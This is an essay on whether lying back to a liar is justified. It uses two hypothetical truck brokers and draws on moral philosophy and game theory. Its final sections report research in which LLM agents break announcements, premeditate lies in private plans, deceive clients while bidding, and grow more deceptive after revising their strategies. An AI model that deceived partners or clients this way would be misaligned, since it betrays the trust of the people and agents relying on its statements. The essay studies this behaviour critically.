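This tradition permits deception largely because the parties are at war. Burlamaqui says that people may use fraud wherever they may lawfully use force, and Vattel allows feints as a way to gain what an army could lawfully take by fighting. Deceiving an enemy can then be more humane, because the alternative is to kill him. Alder may not burn Birch's trucks and could write Birch a letter instead of lying, so it cannot defend a lie as the gentler option.

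Armies also do not usually promise to tell each other where they are, but the brokers did promise to share how many trucks they had free. Under Vattel's rule, this promise obliges them to tell the truth. A Monday figure is therefore more like an envoy's statement at a parley than a feint. Birch's breach does not change this if Alder goes on reporting as usual.

The reasons for never breaking a pledge do not fully apply to brokers either. Two brokers who stop trusting each other can go to court, find other partners or stop dealing with each other rather than fight to the death. A false truck figure therefore does much less damage than a false truce, and Alder could accept an absolute ban on false truces without accepting one on false figures. That would still allow a false figure in the emergency where Alder's bank was about to call in its loan and nothing else could save the firm. But because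 brokers have these other options, Alder will rarely need to send one.

### Alder's options, from silence to a false promise

The table ranks what Alder could do, starting with the least damaging.

| Option | Example | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| **Open silence** | Alder tells Birch that it has stopped reporting. | The exchange of figures, until the firms settle the dispute |
| **Open withholding** | Alder deducts its loss from a bill it owes Birch. | Birch's cash, though a court can order Alder to pay it back |
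| **Stratagem** | Alder sends two empty trucks north in plain view. | Birch's judgment of the market, and perhaps that of northern shippers |
| **Misleading truth** | After suspending the exchange, Alder tells Birch on the phone that two of its trucks broke down. | Birch's confidence that Alder is not hiding something important |
| **Lie outside the exchange** | On the same call, Alder says it has only one truck free. | Birch's trust in what Alder says |
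| **False Monday figure** | Alder reports one truck when it has eight. | Birch's trust in what Alder says, and the agreement |
| **False promise** | Alder offers to report honestly again if Birch pays, but plans to lie. | The means of settling this dispute or any later one |

Parts of this order are debatable. Withholding money could cost Birch more than a stratagem would, but Birch can see what Alder is doing and dispute it. Some people think a misleading truth is as bad as a lie, since both aim to cause a false belief. A misleading truth would certainly be no better than a lie if Alder used it in a Monday report to get around the agreement, like the captive who briefly returned to Hannibal's camp and then claimed to have kept his oath.

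Alder's options need different justifications. Birch's breach is enough to justify open silence, and it can justify open withholding if Alder is owed the money. The stratagem doesn't depend on the breach, because the agreement covers only the Monday figures. But if northern shippers see the trucks and turn down other offers, Alder has misled people who are not its competitors. A deliberately misleading answer, a lie or a false figure needs a justification beyond the breach, such as an emergency.

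A false promise to settle is the closest thing in the brokers' dispute to a false truce. If Birch paid and then found out that Alder was still lying, Birch would have little reason to accept another offer, even a sincere one. Even in an emergency, such as needing Birch's payment by Friday, Alder would not need to make a false promise, because it could make the same offer sincerely.

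## Weighing the precedent

If Alder gave a false figure next Monday and Cedar, the honest third broker, found out, Cedar would learn that Alder sometimes lies to its partners and would have to guess when. Cedar might then trust Alder less, start lying too, or cite Alder's lie as an excuse. To weigh this precedent, Alder has to think of its reply as a policy that others can see and predict.

### Three policies

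Suppose every broker in the market knows which policy Alder follows.

If the policy is "never lie," other brokers can believe Alder's figures. A dishonest partner can also be sure that Alder will not lie back, but this is a limited advantage because Alder can still stop sending it figures. The policy is worst for Alder when refusing to answer would give away a secret, such as where it is hiding a driver from a violent man.

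If the policy is "lie when it helps," nobody has a reason to believe Alder. Its partners would ignore its figures, so Alder could not profit from lying. They might as well send false figures back, which would leave each broker with 1 a week, or 2 if they stopped the exchange.

If Alder lied only to proven liars, it would still lie to some honest partners, because it will sometimes be wrong about who has lied. In the earlier example, only about 40% of the reports that failed two independent checks were lies. If Alder counted two failed checks as proof and sent a false figure in return each time, about 60% of its lies would go to partners that had not lied. Under the same policy, those partners would then lie to Alder in return.

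Better proof reduces this problem, and Alder's evidence against Birch is much better than two failed checks. But the policy also gives every broker that wants to lie a reason to accuse its partner first. Once a liar suspects Alder has caught it, the liar will stop believing Alder's figures. Korsgaard's defence of lying to a deceiver avoids this difficulty only because the deceiver thinks nobody has detected his deception.

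### How one lie can become ten

Ten traders might differ only in how many others must lie before they will. The first lies without waiting for anyone, the second lies after one other trader has, the third after two, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first trader's lie leads the second to lie, their two lies lead the third to lie, and eventually all ten are lying.

If the second trader's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first trader still lies, but no one else will lie after seeing only one example, so the lying stops there. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. A visitor who saw ten liars in one market and one in the other might conclude that the two groups had very different morals, although nine of the ten traders are the same in both. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in 1978 to explain why one crowd may riot while a similar one does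 not.

The outcome depends greatly on which trader is more patient. Raising the tenth trader's threshold from 9 to 10 would still leave nine liars in the market.

It also matters who lies first. So far every lie has counted equally, but people hear more about what a large firm does and may be more willing to copy it. Suppose the first trader is so prominent that its lie counts as two. In the second market, both traders with a threshold of 2 then lie as well. Their lies raise the count to four, and all ten traders again end up lying, despite the second trader's extra patience.

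A prominent agent therefore has more reason than others to answer a lie without lying, because the same false figure can do more damage when a prominent agent gives it. A small firm like Alder can also be prominent. If brokers in its area have only recently begun to exchange figures, many of them may be watching how its dispute with Birch ends.

Real traders may not behave like this. Johnson's small experiment found no clear sign that people who had heard a lie told more lies to strangers. The traders in the example also count every lie, whatever prompted it. If they ignored lies told to known liars, Alder's reply would not encourage them to deceive honest partners. But they would have to know which lies those were.

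### Telling punishment from cheating

Game theorists have studied a similar problem in models of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. One player, the donor, can accept a small loss to give another player a larger benefit. Other players may watch and change their opinion of the donor.

Under the simplest rule, called image scoring, helping someone raises a player's score and refusing lowers it. In 2001, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues noted that the results of two experiments with people were compatible with this rule. But the rule makes no exception for refusals meant as punishment. If Alder stopped sending figures to Birch because Birch lied, Cedar would think less of Alder, so Alder may keep helping Birch just to protect its own reputation.

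The economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule in 1986 that avoids this. Under his standing rule, a player does wrong only by refusing to help someone in good standing, so Alder can cut off a cheat without losing its own standing. Contrite tit for tat uses the same idea between two players.

Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, also thinks people are likely to come to see a rule as moral if nearly everyone in their community follows it and each person who follows it benefits when the people he deals with do too. The standing rule could plausibly meet both conditions among brokers. This would explain why they believed punishing a cheat was right, but the belief could still be mistaken.

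Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for every rule of this kind that could keep people cooperating. In their model, an observer who judges a donor can consider what the donor did, whether the recipient was good or bad, and whether the donor was good or bad beforehand. Combining each way of judging with each way of acting gives 4,096 possible strategies. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, sustain cooperation. All eight approve of helping a good player and disapprove of refusing to, but they differ over how to treat bad players. The table compares image scoring with two of the eight.

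| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps a good player** | Good | Good | Good |
| **Refuses a good player** | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| **Helps a bad player** | Good | Good | Bad |
| **Refuses a bad player** | Bad | Good | Good |

*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) reports that a population following one of the leading eight norms cooperates fully and resists invasion by other norms, provided all information is public. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies exactly which norms are stable when people share the same opinions but sometimes make errors. Its analysis reproduces the leading eight and covers more general cases.

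These models support Alder openly suspending its reports more than they support it sending a false figure. In the models, a donor defects by doing nothing, much as Alder would if it stopped reporting. Sending a false figure is an action against Birch, and it works only if Birch does not notice. If Cedar did not know about the punishment either, it could not approve of it.

People also seem to approve of justified punishment less than the theory requires. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) asked people to judge everyday scenarios. Participants rated refusing to help a bad person as neither good nor bad, but in the models, stable cooperation depends on people rating it as good. A later experiment, in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025), used three levels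 of reputation. Helping raised a person's reputation by one level and refusing generally lowered it by one, but refusing a bad person left it unchanged.

So if Alder openly suspends the exchange, it can probably keep its good name but should not expect to gain from punishing Birch. It will also need to explain its reasons. Okada (2020) points out in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* that a punisher's reputation may suffer when others misunderstand his motives.

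### When observers disagree

The leading eight work well when everyone agrees about who is good. Suppose Cedar wrongly believes that Dogwood, an honest broker, has lied, and stops sending it figures. Alder still thinks well of Dogwood, so it sees Cedar mistreating an honest firm and cuts Cedar off. Another broker, who thinks well of Cedar, then cuts off Alder. All three are following the standing rule as they understand it. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) explains that such disagreements can multiply because they affect how people interpret later actions.

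Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues simulated this problem in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). Each player kept a private list of who was good and who was bad. In the main simulations, players had a 90% chance of learning what happened between two others and misread 5% of what they observed. The researchers tested the leading eight one at a time, each in competition with both players who always helped and players who never did. Players tended to copy those who were earning more.

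Most of the eight did badly:

- Four of them, including simple standing and stern judging, each made up less than 1% of play. Players who never helped took over almost completely.
- Two others lasted less than a third of the time.
- One made up half of play, but its followers came to regard everyone as bad and never helped anybody.
- Only one, called consistent standing, did well against its competitors, making up 89% of play.

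Under each of the four least successful norms, a bad player earns a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player. Players who never helped anyone could therefore earn good reputations by refusing each other. When a third of the population never helped anyone, followers of these norms regarded 31% to 50% of that third as good. A policy of lying only to liars has a similar loophole, because two habitual liars could each claim to be punishing the other.

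Under consistent standing, only one action counts as good in each situation. For example, a good player must refuse to help a bad one, but a bad player must help another bad player. Even under this norm, players rarely cooperated more than about 65% of the time, because they took so long to recover from one disagreement that others arose in the meantime.

In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) suggest a possible remedy, which is to grade people on a scale instead of sorting them into good and bad. A single misunderstanding then need not ruin anyone's reputation. Cedar could do this by treating one doubtful report about Alder as a reason for caution and waiting for more evidence before cutting Alder off.

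### Gossip about who lied first

The players in these simulations never talk to each other, but real brokers do. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which gossip changed people's beliefs and made their behaviour more alike, even though they had all seen the same events. They suggest that norms that fail when opinions are private may succeed when people share and discuss what they know. This favours telling Cedar that Birch lied and showing it the customer's record of Birch's eight-truck offer.

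Gossip can also be false. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other people's. When outside information became unreliable, players tended to ignore it.

Something similar could happen to the excuse "they lied first." Suppose brokers catch 100 firms sending false figures, 20 of which were answering an earlier lie. If all 100 say the other side lied first, Cedar learns nothing from the excuse, and the chance that any one firm's excuse is true remains 20%. If only a quarter of the other 80 dare to use the excuse, the chance rises to 50%. But the more readily people accept the excuse, the more tempting it is to use falsely. If Cedar therefore ignores it, firms that really were provoked will look no better than the rest.

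Alder can avoid much of this by complaining before it does anything that Birch could complain about. Now, Alder can show that Birch sent a false figure, and Birch has no evidence against Alder. If Alder sends a false figure too, Birch may find evidence of it. Outsiders would then have to work out who lied first, and many would not try.

### Why people trust absolute honesty

A broker choosing a policy might want to know which one people trust most. The psychologist Emma Levine has studied this with several colleagues.

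The first set of experiments, in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023), compared speakers who said "It is never okay to lie" with speakers who said "It is sometimes okay to lie." Both then told equivalent lies, which made the first group hypocrites. Across six studies with 3,545 participants, people generally judged the second group, who had been frank about lying, more harshly. In the first five studies, the hypocrites' average moral rating was 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations higher, a modest to fairly large difference.

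Few participants believed that lying is always wrong. But when a speaker said it was, they took this as a sign that he would be honest in future, even after he had lied. Speakers who admitted that lying is sometimes acceptable also did worse than those who had said nothing on the question.

In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues looked at behaviour instead of stated principles. Some speakers told the truth without finding out how it would affect the listener, while others found out before deciding what to say. Participants rated the first group as more ethical and trusted them more, although most people approve of some lies that help the listener.

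Jensen and colleagues propose, as an explanation, that people care more about avoiding harmful lies than about allowing helpful ones. They cite an earlier experiment in which a speaker could either take $2 and leave a partner nothing, or take $1.75 and give the partner $1. Depending on the version, the speaker had to lie or tell the truth to get a given outcome. Participants rated the speaker's morality on a seven-point scale.

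| | Helped the partner | Harmed the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 5.59 | 4.31 |
| **Lie** | 4.80 | 3.16 |

Replacing a harmful truth with a helpful lie raises the rating by 0.49, while replacing a helpful truth with a harmful lie lowers it by 2.43. If we crudely assume that ratings can be added up, a speaker would need about five helpful lies to make up for one harmful one. Someone who is always honest avoids the risk of telling a harmful lie. Consistent with this explanation, participants' preference for unconditional honesty weakened when they were certain that looking for information would not lead to a harmful lie.

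A broker that lies only to proven liars also looks at the evidence before deciding whether to be honest. Cedar might reasonably worry that Alder will interpret that evidence to suit itself. But these experiments did not test honesty that depends on whether the listener has lied. People might judge it more kindly, since an honest listener could expect the truth.

The results also show why reputation is a poor guide to what is right. In the studies by Huppert and colleagues, people preferred speakers who had misrepresented their own standards. If Alder cared only about its reputation, it might announce that it never lies and then lie when it thought nobody would notice. Birch did something similar when it agreed to tell the truth and then repeated its false figure.

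### Exceptions that others can know about

Some writers have tried to find a policy that permits a few lies and still works when everyone knows about it. The computer scientist Paul Christiano proposes one in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He chooses the action whose consequences he would like best if choosing it made everyone know he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he considers how much worse things would have gone if the other person had known from the start that he would break it. They would usually have gone much worse, because he made the promise so that the other person would rely on him.

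His earlier *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013) uses a similar idea. Its theory recommends whichever action would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. A friend would not have confided in someone whose theory recommended betraying confidences, so the theory recommends keeping them.

People cannot see Christiano's future choices, but they can learn from his past behaviour, his reputation, and what they know of people like him. He thinks these clues together have nearly the same effect. He also argues that a small chance of discovery does not much reduce the expected damage from a betrayal. If the chance is 5% instead of 50%, people have a tenth as many opportunities to see how he behaves in such cases, so each discovery may affect their opinion of him about ten times as much. One reader objected that people's feelings about deceit do not follow such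 a neat rule, which seems fair.

Christiano's rule does permit some lies. If someone asks him a question and refusing to answer would reveal the secret, he will probably lie. At first he was also willing to retaliate, without direct benefit, against people who had wronged him because they expected to get away with it. About six years later he wrote that he had become more hesitant and was mostly unwilling to do this unless people had opted in to retaliation, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit. The brokers could opt in by leaving deposits with an arbitrator.

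Benjamin Hoffman objects in *Taking integrity literally* (2017) that the rule gives too much weight to what other people would think. Someone who hid Anne Frank's family would have disappointed his Nazi neighbours, but Hoffman thinks their disappointment should have little or no moral weight. Christiano had replied that the neighbours need only know that a person would behave subversively if he were a dissident. Hoffman answers that revealing even this was dangerous under the Nazis. A rule of this kind needs some principle for deciding whose expectations count.

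Hoffman suggests separating the parts of a relationship in which people try to inform each other from those in which they try to conceal things. This distinction is useful for the brokers, who cooperate when they report their trucks and compete when they bid for loads. Birch can reasonably complain if Alder uses the Monday report to mislead it, but not if Alder hides its bidding plans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* (2018) offers another policy. People should lie only when a highly honest person would, and they should answer with complete honesty when asked in what hypothetical circumstances they would lie. For example, Yudkowsky would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic, and he would say so if you asked him about that hypothetical.

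Yudkowsky considers the simpler solution of always refusing to confirm or deny certain things. A navy can do this when asked which submarines carry nuclear weapons. But someone who might one day hide a fugitive would have to refuse every day to say what he did last night, even when he had nothing to hide, or his refusal would give him away. Yudkowsky therefore allows the lie, but he also forbids people to use questions about hypothetical lies to extract secrets. A partner may ask in general when Alder would send a false figure, but not whether it sent one last week.

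Suppose that before the two firms made their agreement, Birch had asked Alder, "If you caught us lying, would you secretly lie to us?" If Alder had said yes, Birch would have known to ignore Alder's figures whenever it thought it had been caught. If Alder had said no, it would now have to keep to that answer.

Yudkowsky stresses that admitting when one would lie does not make the lie acceptable. The speaker has to be willing to defend each exception in public, even to people who have never heard of the code. He worries that many people will ignore this requirement and treat the code as permission to lie. He also suspects that rules with exceptions carry less weight in people's minds, and that the whole idea may be too subtle to work. Another problem, based on the findings of Huppert and colleagues, is that people may distrust someone for being frank about his exceptions.

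A reply, *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases* (2019), argues that rules about outright lies leave most deception untouched. In its example, a scientist in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* could discredit a good metal without writing a false sentence, by reporting that a crack "may" appear after heavy use and that unknown reactions "cannot be entirely discounted." Alder could do much the same by telling Birch that two of its trucks had broken down. The reply concedes that a ban on lying does the most good between adversaries, because an enemy limited to true statements can do less harm than one who can make things up. The ban would therefore still give Birch some protection, but Alder should also ask whether it could defend a misleading truth in public.

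### What others would learn from Alder's reply

Alder can apply these ideas by writing out its policy as though every partner would read it.

An honest broker could accept the policy "If we can show that you lied, we will stop sending you figures until you pay for our losses." If Alder accused it by mistake, the broker would lose little, because it would know about the accusation and could answer it. Cedar could copy the policy without lying, and Alder could even write it into its next agreement.

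An honest broker would have good reason to refuse the terms "If we decide that you lied, we may send you false figures without telling you," because it could not correct a mistaken accusation it had never heard.

The second policy could easily lose Alder more than it gains. Deceiving an honest Birch next Monday would gain Alder 2. Suppose another broker hears about it and refuses to exchange figures with Alder, so Alder gets 2 a week from that broker instead of 3. That would cancel the gain in two weeks.

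The emergency case is harder. Alder's policy might be, "If your lie has left us days from failing, and nothing else can save the firm, we may send you a false figure." Liars who read this would have some reason to doubt Alder's figures whenever they thought Alder was desperate, so the lie might not work. But an honest broker could probably accept the exception, since it would rarely apply and the broker might one day need it too. Alder could also defend it to Cedar, as long as Alder had not harmed Cedar to save itself.

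If Alder sends a false figure in that emergency, it should tell Birch and Cedar once the bank has its money, and show them the evidence. They might still trust Alder less. But if they discovered the lie themselves, they would have little reason to believe that the emergency was real or that Alder would not lie again in an ordinary week.

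## Judging AI agents that break promises to each other

Suppose Alder and Birch delegate their Monday reports to AI agents, programs built on large language models that can send messages and make decisions with little supervision. If Birch's agent sends a false figure, Alder might find out why more easily than if a clerk had sent it, because an agent can write out a private plan before it sends a message, and its owner can keep the plan. If Birch shared the plan, Alder could see whether the agent had planned to mislead it and whether the plan mentioned an earlier lie by Alder's agent.

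Researchers have begun to compare what AI agents plan, announce and do. Their results so far suggest that agents often break promises before anyone has betrayed them.

### Comparing plans, announcements and actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play games for ten rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do, what it would announce, and how it would react to the others.
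2. The agents announced their intended actions one after another, each seeing the announcements made before its own.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its action.

Each agent then learned what the others had done and earned. It rated their trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and its ratings and comments became part of its instructions for the next round.

An agent broke its commitment if its action differed from its announcement. The researchers called the break premeditated if the agent had already planned to announce one thing and do another. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in six games. They ran each of 126 conditions 20 times. Of these conditions, 18 used a single model and 108 used a mixture of two.

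One of the games, the diner's dilemma, resembles the brokers' weekly choice. Five diners agree to split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives its diner $10 of enjoyment and adds $8 to the bill, while a cheap one gives $5 and adds $2. Each diner nets $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But whatever the others order, a diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains $3.80, because the switch brings $5 more enjoyment and raises that diner's share of the bill by only $1.20.

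### Broken announcements in the first round

When all five agents used the same model, the share of announcements they broke ranged from 0% for Claude in one game to 98.6% for Llama in another. Each model varied widely between games, though none covered that whole range. The table gives the percentage of announcements broken in the first, second and tenth rounds.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
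|---|---|---|---|
| **Splitting a restaurant bill** | 90, 97, 92 | 100, 6, 21 | 96, 99, 98 |
| **Paying into a shared fund** | 97, 62, 5 | 100, 17, 8 | 89, 87, 90 |
| **Fishing in a lake that can collapse** | 86, 77, 71 | 95, 76, 41 | 31, 9, 7 |
| **Volunteering to bear a cost for the group** | 10, 19, 33 | 60, 68, 58 | 98, 41, 70 |
| **Visiting a bar that is fun only if uncrowded** | 46, 32, 43 | 39, 45, 27 | 100, 99, 99 |
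| **Working for a reward set by the lowest effort** | 57, 19, 11 | 0, 0, 0 | 72, 52, 10 |

In ten of these eighteen combinations of model and game, agents broke at least 86% of their announcements in the first round. They had no memory of earlier games, so they could not have been responding to a breach. An agent might have expected the others to lie, but acting on that expectation is Machiavelli's defence, not retaliation. In the bill-splitting game, the expectation would not change which dish it is best to order, because the expensive dish gives a higher payoff whether or not the others lie.

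After the first round, it is harder to tell why agents broke their word. Where nearly all of them broke it in the first round, every later break followed an earlier one, and some could have been retaliation. But GPT agents splitting a bill broke 90% of their announcements in the first round, before any provocation, and 97% in the second, so provocation can explain little of their behaviour.

Claude agents in the same game all broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, the opposite of retaliation. Their average payoff stayed at about $2, what they would get if everyone ordered the expensive dish, so they had not become more cooperative. They mostly kept ordering it but began to say so. This is similar to Alder's option of openly suspending the exchange, except that the Claude agents could not claim to have started out honest.

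Claude agents became both more honest and more cooperative in a game where players contribute to a shared fund. The average payoff is 5 tokens plus half the average contribution. Their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so their average contribution rose from zero to about two tokens. GPT agents became just as honest, but their average payoff ended at 5.03, so they were truthfully announcing that they would contribute almost nothing.

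GPT came closest to a pattern of retaliation in the volunteering game, where it started fairly honest and broke its word more often later. Shi and colleagues think it learned to take advantage of agents that were willing to volunteer, but the results do not rule out that it was reacting to agents that had offered to volunteer and then had not.

### What counts as breaking a promise

Some agents broke their announcements generously. Llama agents splitting a bill usually announced that they would order the expensive meal, then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their announcements and still earned an average of $2.99, almost the highest average possible for the group of five. GPT agents broke 96.7% by announcing cheap and ordering expensive, and earned an average of $2.00. Only the GPT agents defected in the usual sense. Yet Llama agents gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07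 out of 5, on a scale that measured whether others followed through.

It is also unclear whether these announcements were promises. The researchers asked the agents only to announce what they intended to do, and the rules did not make the announcements binding. An agent that announces an intention it does not have may be lying without breaking a promise. An agent that changes its mind after hearing the others may have neither lied nor broken a promise.

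The private plans help to separate these cases. In the bill-splitting game, GPT had planned to break nearly all of the announcements it broke. In the volunteering game, it had planned to break only 4.5% of them, and it usually planned and announced the same action and then did something else. In the bar game, it had planned to break about a third.

Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation because a written plan is itself text generated by the model and may not reflect the computation that produced the action. They may also have encouraged deception by telling each agent to maximize its outcome and asking it separately what it would do and what it would say. At the final stage, they reminded the agent of its plan, which may have made it more likely to follow through. They warn against using their rates to estimate how often agents deceive outside these conditions.

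If Alder obtained a plan from Birch's agent that read "report four trucks so that Alder turns loads away," the plan would be good evidence of a lie. An innocent-looking plan would be weaker evidence of honesty, because the agent's real reasons might not appear in it. Alder should check either plan against the dispatch records.

### When two models read an announcement differently

In the mixed groups, some agents did much worse than others. According to Shi and colleagues, this is because Llama acts as though announcements are commitments it can rely on, while GPT and Claude act as though they are cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. The table shows what happened in the bill-splitting game when one Llama agent announced first in a group with four agents of another model. The last row is estimated from the payoffs, assuming that the other four always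 ordered the expensive option.

| | With four GPT agents | With four Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama's average payoff** | $0.82 | $0.02 |
| **The others' average payoff** | $2.37 | $2.62 |
| **Llama's deception rate** | 47% | 55% |
| **The others' deception rate** | 79% | 14% |
| **How often Llama ordered cheap** | about 31% | about 52% |

The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, despite having heard everyone else's announcements.

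The explanation that Llama took announcements at face value fits the GPT group reasonably well. The GPT agents usually announced that they would order the cheap dish and then did not, and Llama sometimes ordered it and paid for their meals. But the explanation fits the Claude group badly, because Claude's low deception rate implies that it usually announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Llama should then have ordered the cheap dish less often with Claude than with GPT, but it did so more often.

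Another result is hard to explain this way. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned $4.38 on average, $2.85 more than the GPT agents. The models clearly behaved differently and may well have interpreted announcements differently, but that does not seem to fully explain the difference in earnings.

Even so, it is harder to say who defected first because the announcements can be interpreted in different ways. If an announcement is binding, the GPT agents broke their promises to Llama in the first round. If it is not binding, there was no agreement to break, but a GPT agent that meant Llama to believe a false announcement still tried to deceive it.

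Counting broken announcements would not show whether retaliation is justified either. In the Claude group, Llama broke its word far more often than the agents that profited at its expense. But Llama seems to have usually announced the expensive dish and then, when it broke its word, ordered a cheaper one, so many of those breaks probably cost Llama money and helped Claude. A rule that allowed retaliation against whichever agent broke its word more often would have let Claude retaliate against Llama, even though Llama was already losing money to Claude.

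The brokers could have the same problem if Birch's agent treated "four trucks" as an opening position and Alder's agent treated it as a count. Each firm could then sincerely believe the other had started the dispute. The firms could reduce this risk by giving both agents the same written definition of a Monday figure and telling them the figure must be true. They should then test the two agents together, since Shi and colleagues did not study whether such instructions remove the mismatch.

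### Lies that answer no earlier lie

Models also break their announcements in games with only one round, where retaliation is impossible. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a single decision in the same six games, with groups of three to five players. The models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, mostly in ways that served their own interest.

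However, the researchers had assigned those announcements rather than letting the models choose them. A person might feel little obligation to keep a promise that someone else had written for them. This design may also help explain why most of the models' explanations for 20,428 broken announcements showed no explicit awareness of breaking a promise, as rated by another model, GPT-5.1. A model that doesn't acknowledge breaking a promise can hardly be using someone else's broken promise to justify it.

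Agents also make false declarations in longer and more complicated games. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini managed industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource. Before each turn, they could tell their neighbours whom they planned to attack, if anyone. These declarations were false 44% of the time when the agents' instructions didn't mention lying, and 65% of the time when the instructions said it was allowed.

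The researchers counted every mismatch between a declaration and the next turn's action as a lie. An agent might have sincerely planned an attack and called it off because its target had built more weapons, so the rate of deliberate deception was probably below 44%. But permission alone should not make honest changes of plan much more common, which suggests that many of the additional mismatches were deliberate.

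The agents rarely promised peace and then attacked. These betrayals made up 0.4% to 2% of all declarations, although this figure also depends on how often agents promised peace. More often, they threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or attacked a different neighbour from the one they had named. Attacks on a different neighbour rose from 17% to 34% of declarations when lying was allowed.

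In some versions, each agent could see how truthful its neighbours had been. This made betrayals rarer but left the overall rate of false declarations largely unchanged. An agent declared its plans to all its neighbours and could not lie only to the one that had lied to it, so the setup does not directly test retaliation.

If Alder gave its agent permission to lie only to liars, the agent might start lying more to everyone. Bhandary and colleagues tested a general permission on one model, so a narrower one could work better, but Alder would need to check this before relying on it.

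Agents competing for business can lie to clients who have done nothing wrong. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for a client's business in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had private information about its own abilities, and the client saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o played the client. It also judged which claims were deceptive, and in that role it had access to the private information. In the simplest version, bidders submitted proposals without dialogue. Even when the instructions did not mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

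Each agent then reviewed a session and rewrote its strategy. Afterward, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. The other models also won and deceived more often.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment cannot show this because each agent revised its strategy only once. When the researchers guided the revision towards honesty, one model still won every contest, although around 40% of its turns contained some deception. The honesty-guided strategies also transferred less well to new scenarios than the deceptive ones.

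A bidder might defend its lie by saying that its rival was probably lying too. This resembles Kavka's defensive violation, but here the client would end up hiring a firm that could not do the job. The client had lied to nobody, so a rival's lie is no reason to think the client has lost any claim to the truth.

Agents can also mislead without making false statements. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a few players secretly try to eliminate the rest. The agents, which used Llama 3.2, mostly gave vague or hedged answers and seldom told outright lies. They misled others more under social pressure, but this did not reliably help them win. Because the rules assign some players to deceive, the games show how agents mislead when their role requires it, but not whether they lie in response to being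 lied to.

### Testing whether agents lie back

None of these studies varied whether a partner lied first while keeping everything else the same, and no published experiment on language models seems to have done so. The closest evidence comes from a 2023 study, which Shi and colleagues cite, of GPT-4, a model now several generations old. In a repeated two-player game, GPT-4 defected permanently after a single bad interaction. The players made no announcements, so the study could show that GPT-4 retaliated by defecting but could not test whether it would lie in return.

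Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with a scripted partner that keeps its word in one version and breaks it in another, while the model loses the same amount in both. If the model then lied more often to the partner that had broken its word, the loss alone could not explain the difference. In a third version, the partner could have an innocent explanation, such as a miscount, to test whether the model lies less after an honest mistake than after a broken promise. The model should also be allowed to send no message, so that open silence is an option.

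Dato and colleagues ran a similar comparison with people and found no sign that they lied more to liars. Language models might behave differently, and the results could depend heavily on their instructions. Until someone tests this, an agent's claim that it lied because its partner lied first deserves the same suspicion as a person's. The claim is especially doubtful if the same model also lies in the first round.

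### What developers ask of their models

Even if agents do retaliate, the companies that build them may not want them to. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing how it wants the model to think and behave. Under it, Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including through technically true statements meant to mislead. This rule is nearly absolute. Anthropic's reasons include that honesty is central to cooperation, and that as AI systems become more capable, people will need to be able to trust what those systems tell them.

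Under the constitution, Claude should also treat the AI agents it works with much as it would treat colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith, while staying suitably guarded, taking account of how they behave, and refusing to join in wrongdoing. An agent that followed this advice would trust a liar less and cooperate with it less. Alder could do the same by suspending the exchange.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives less direct guidance on this question. In the editions published in 2025, its rule against lying is mainly about not misleading the user. Under the spec, models also should not, by default, treat instructions that arrive through tools or quoted text as authoritative. This can keep an agent from following a hostile agent's orders, but it does not settle whether the first agent may lie to the hostile one.

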